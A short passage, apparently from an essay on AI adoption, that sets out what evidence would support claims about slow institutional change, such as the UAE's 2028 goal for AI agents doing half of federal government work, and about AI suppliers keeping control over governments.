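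The case for slow change would look stronger if projects never got beyond a pilot, even in governments with plenty of money and few legal limits. The UAE's plan is a useful test because it has a 2028 deadline. If AI agents do half of the federal government's work by then, slow institutions will look like a weaker obstacle, at least in a small, rich state. The claim that suppliers can keep control would look stronger if Chinese companies stopped releasing their best models, or if a government that lost access to a hosted model still had no adequate replacement months later.
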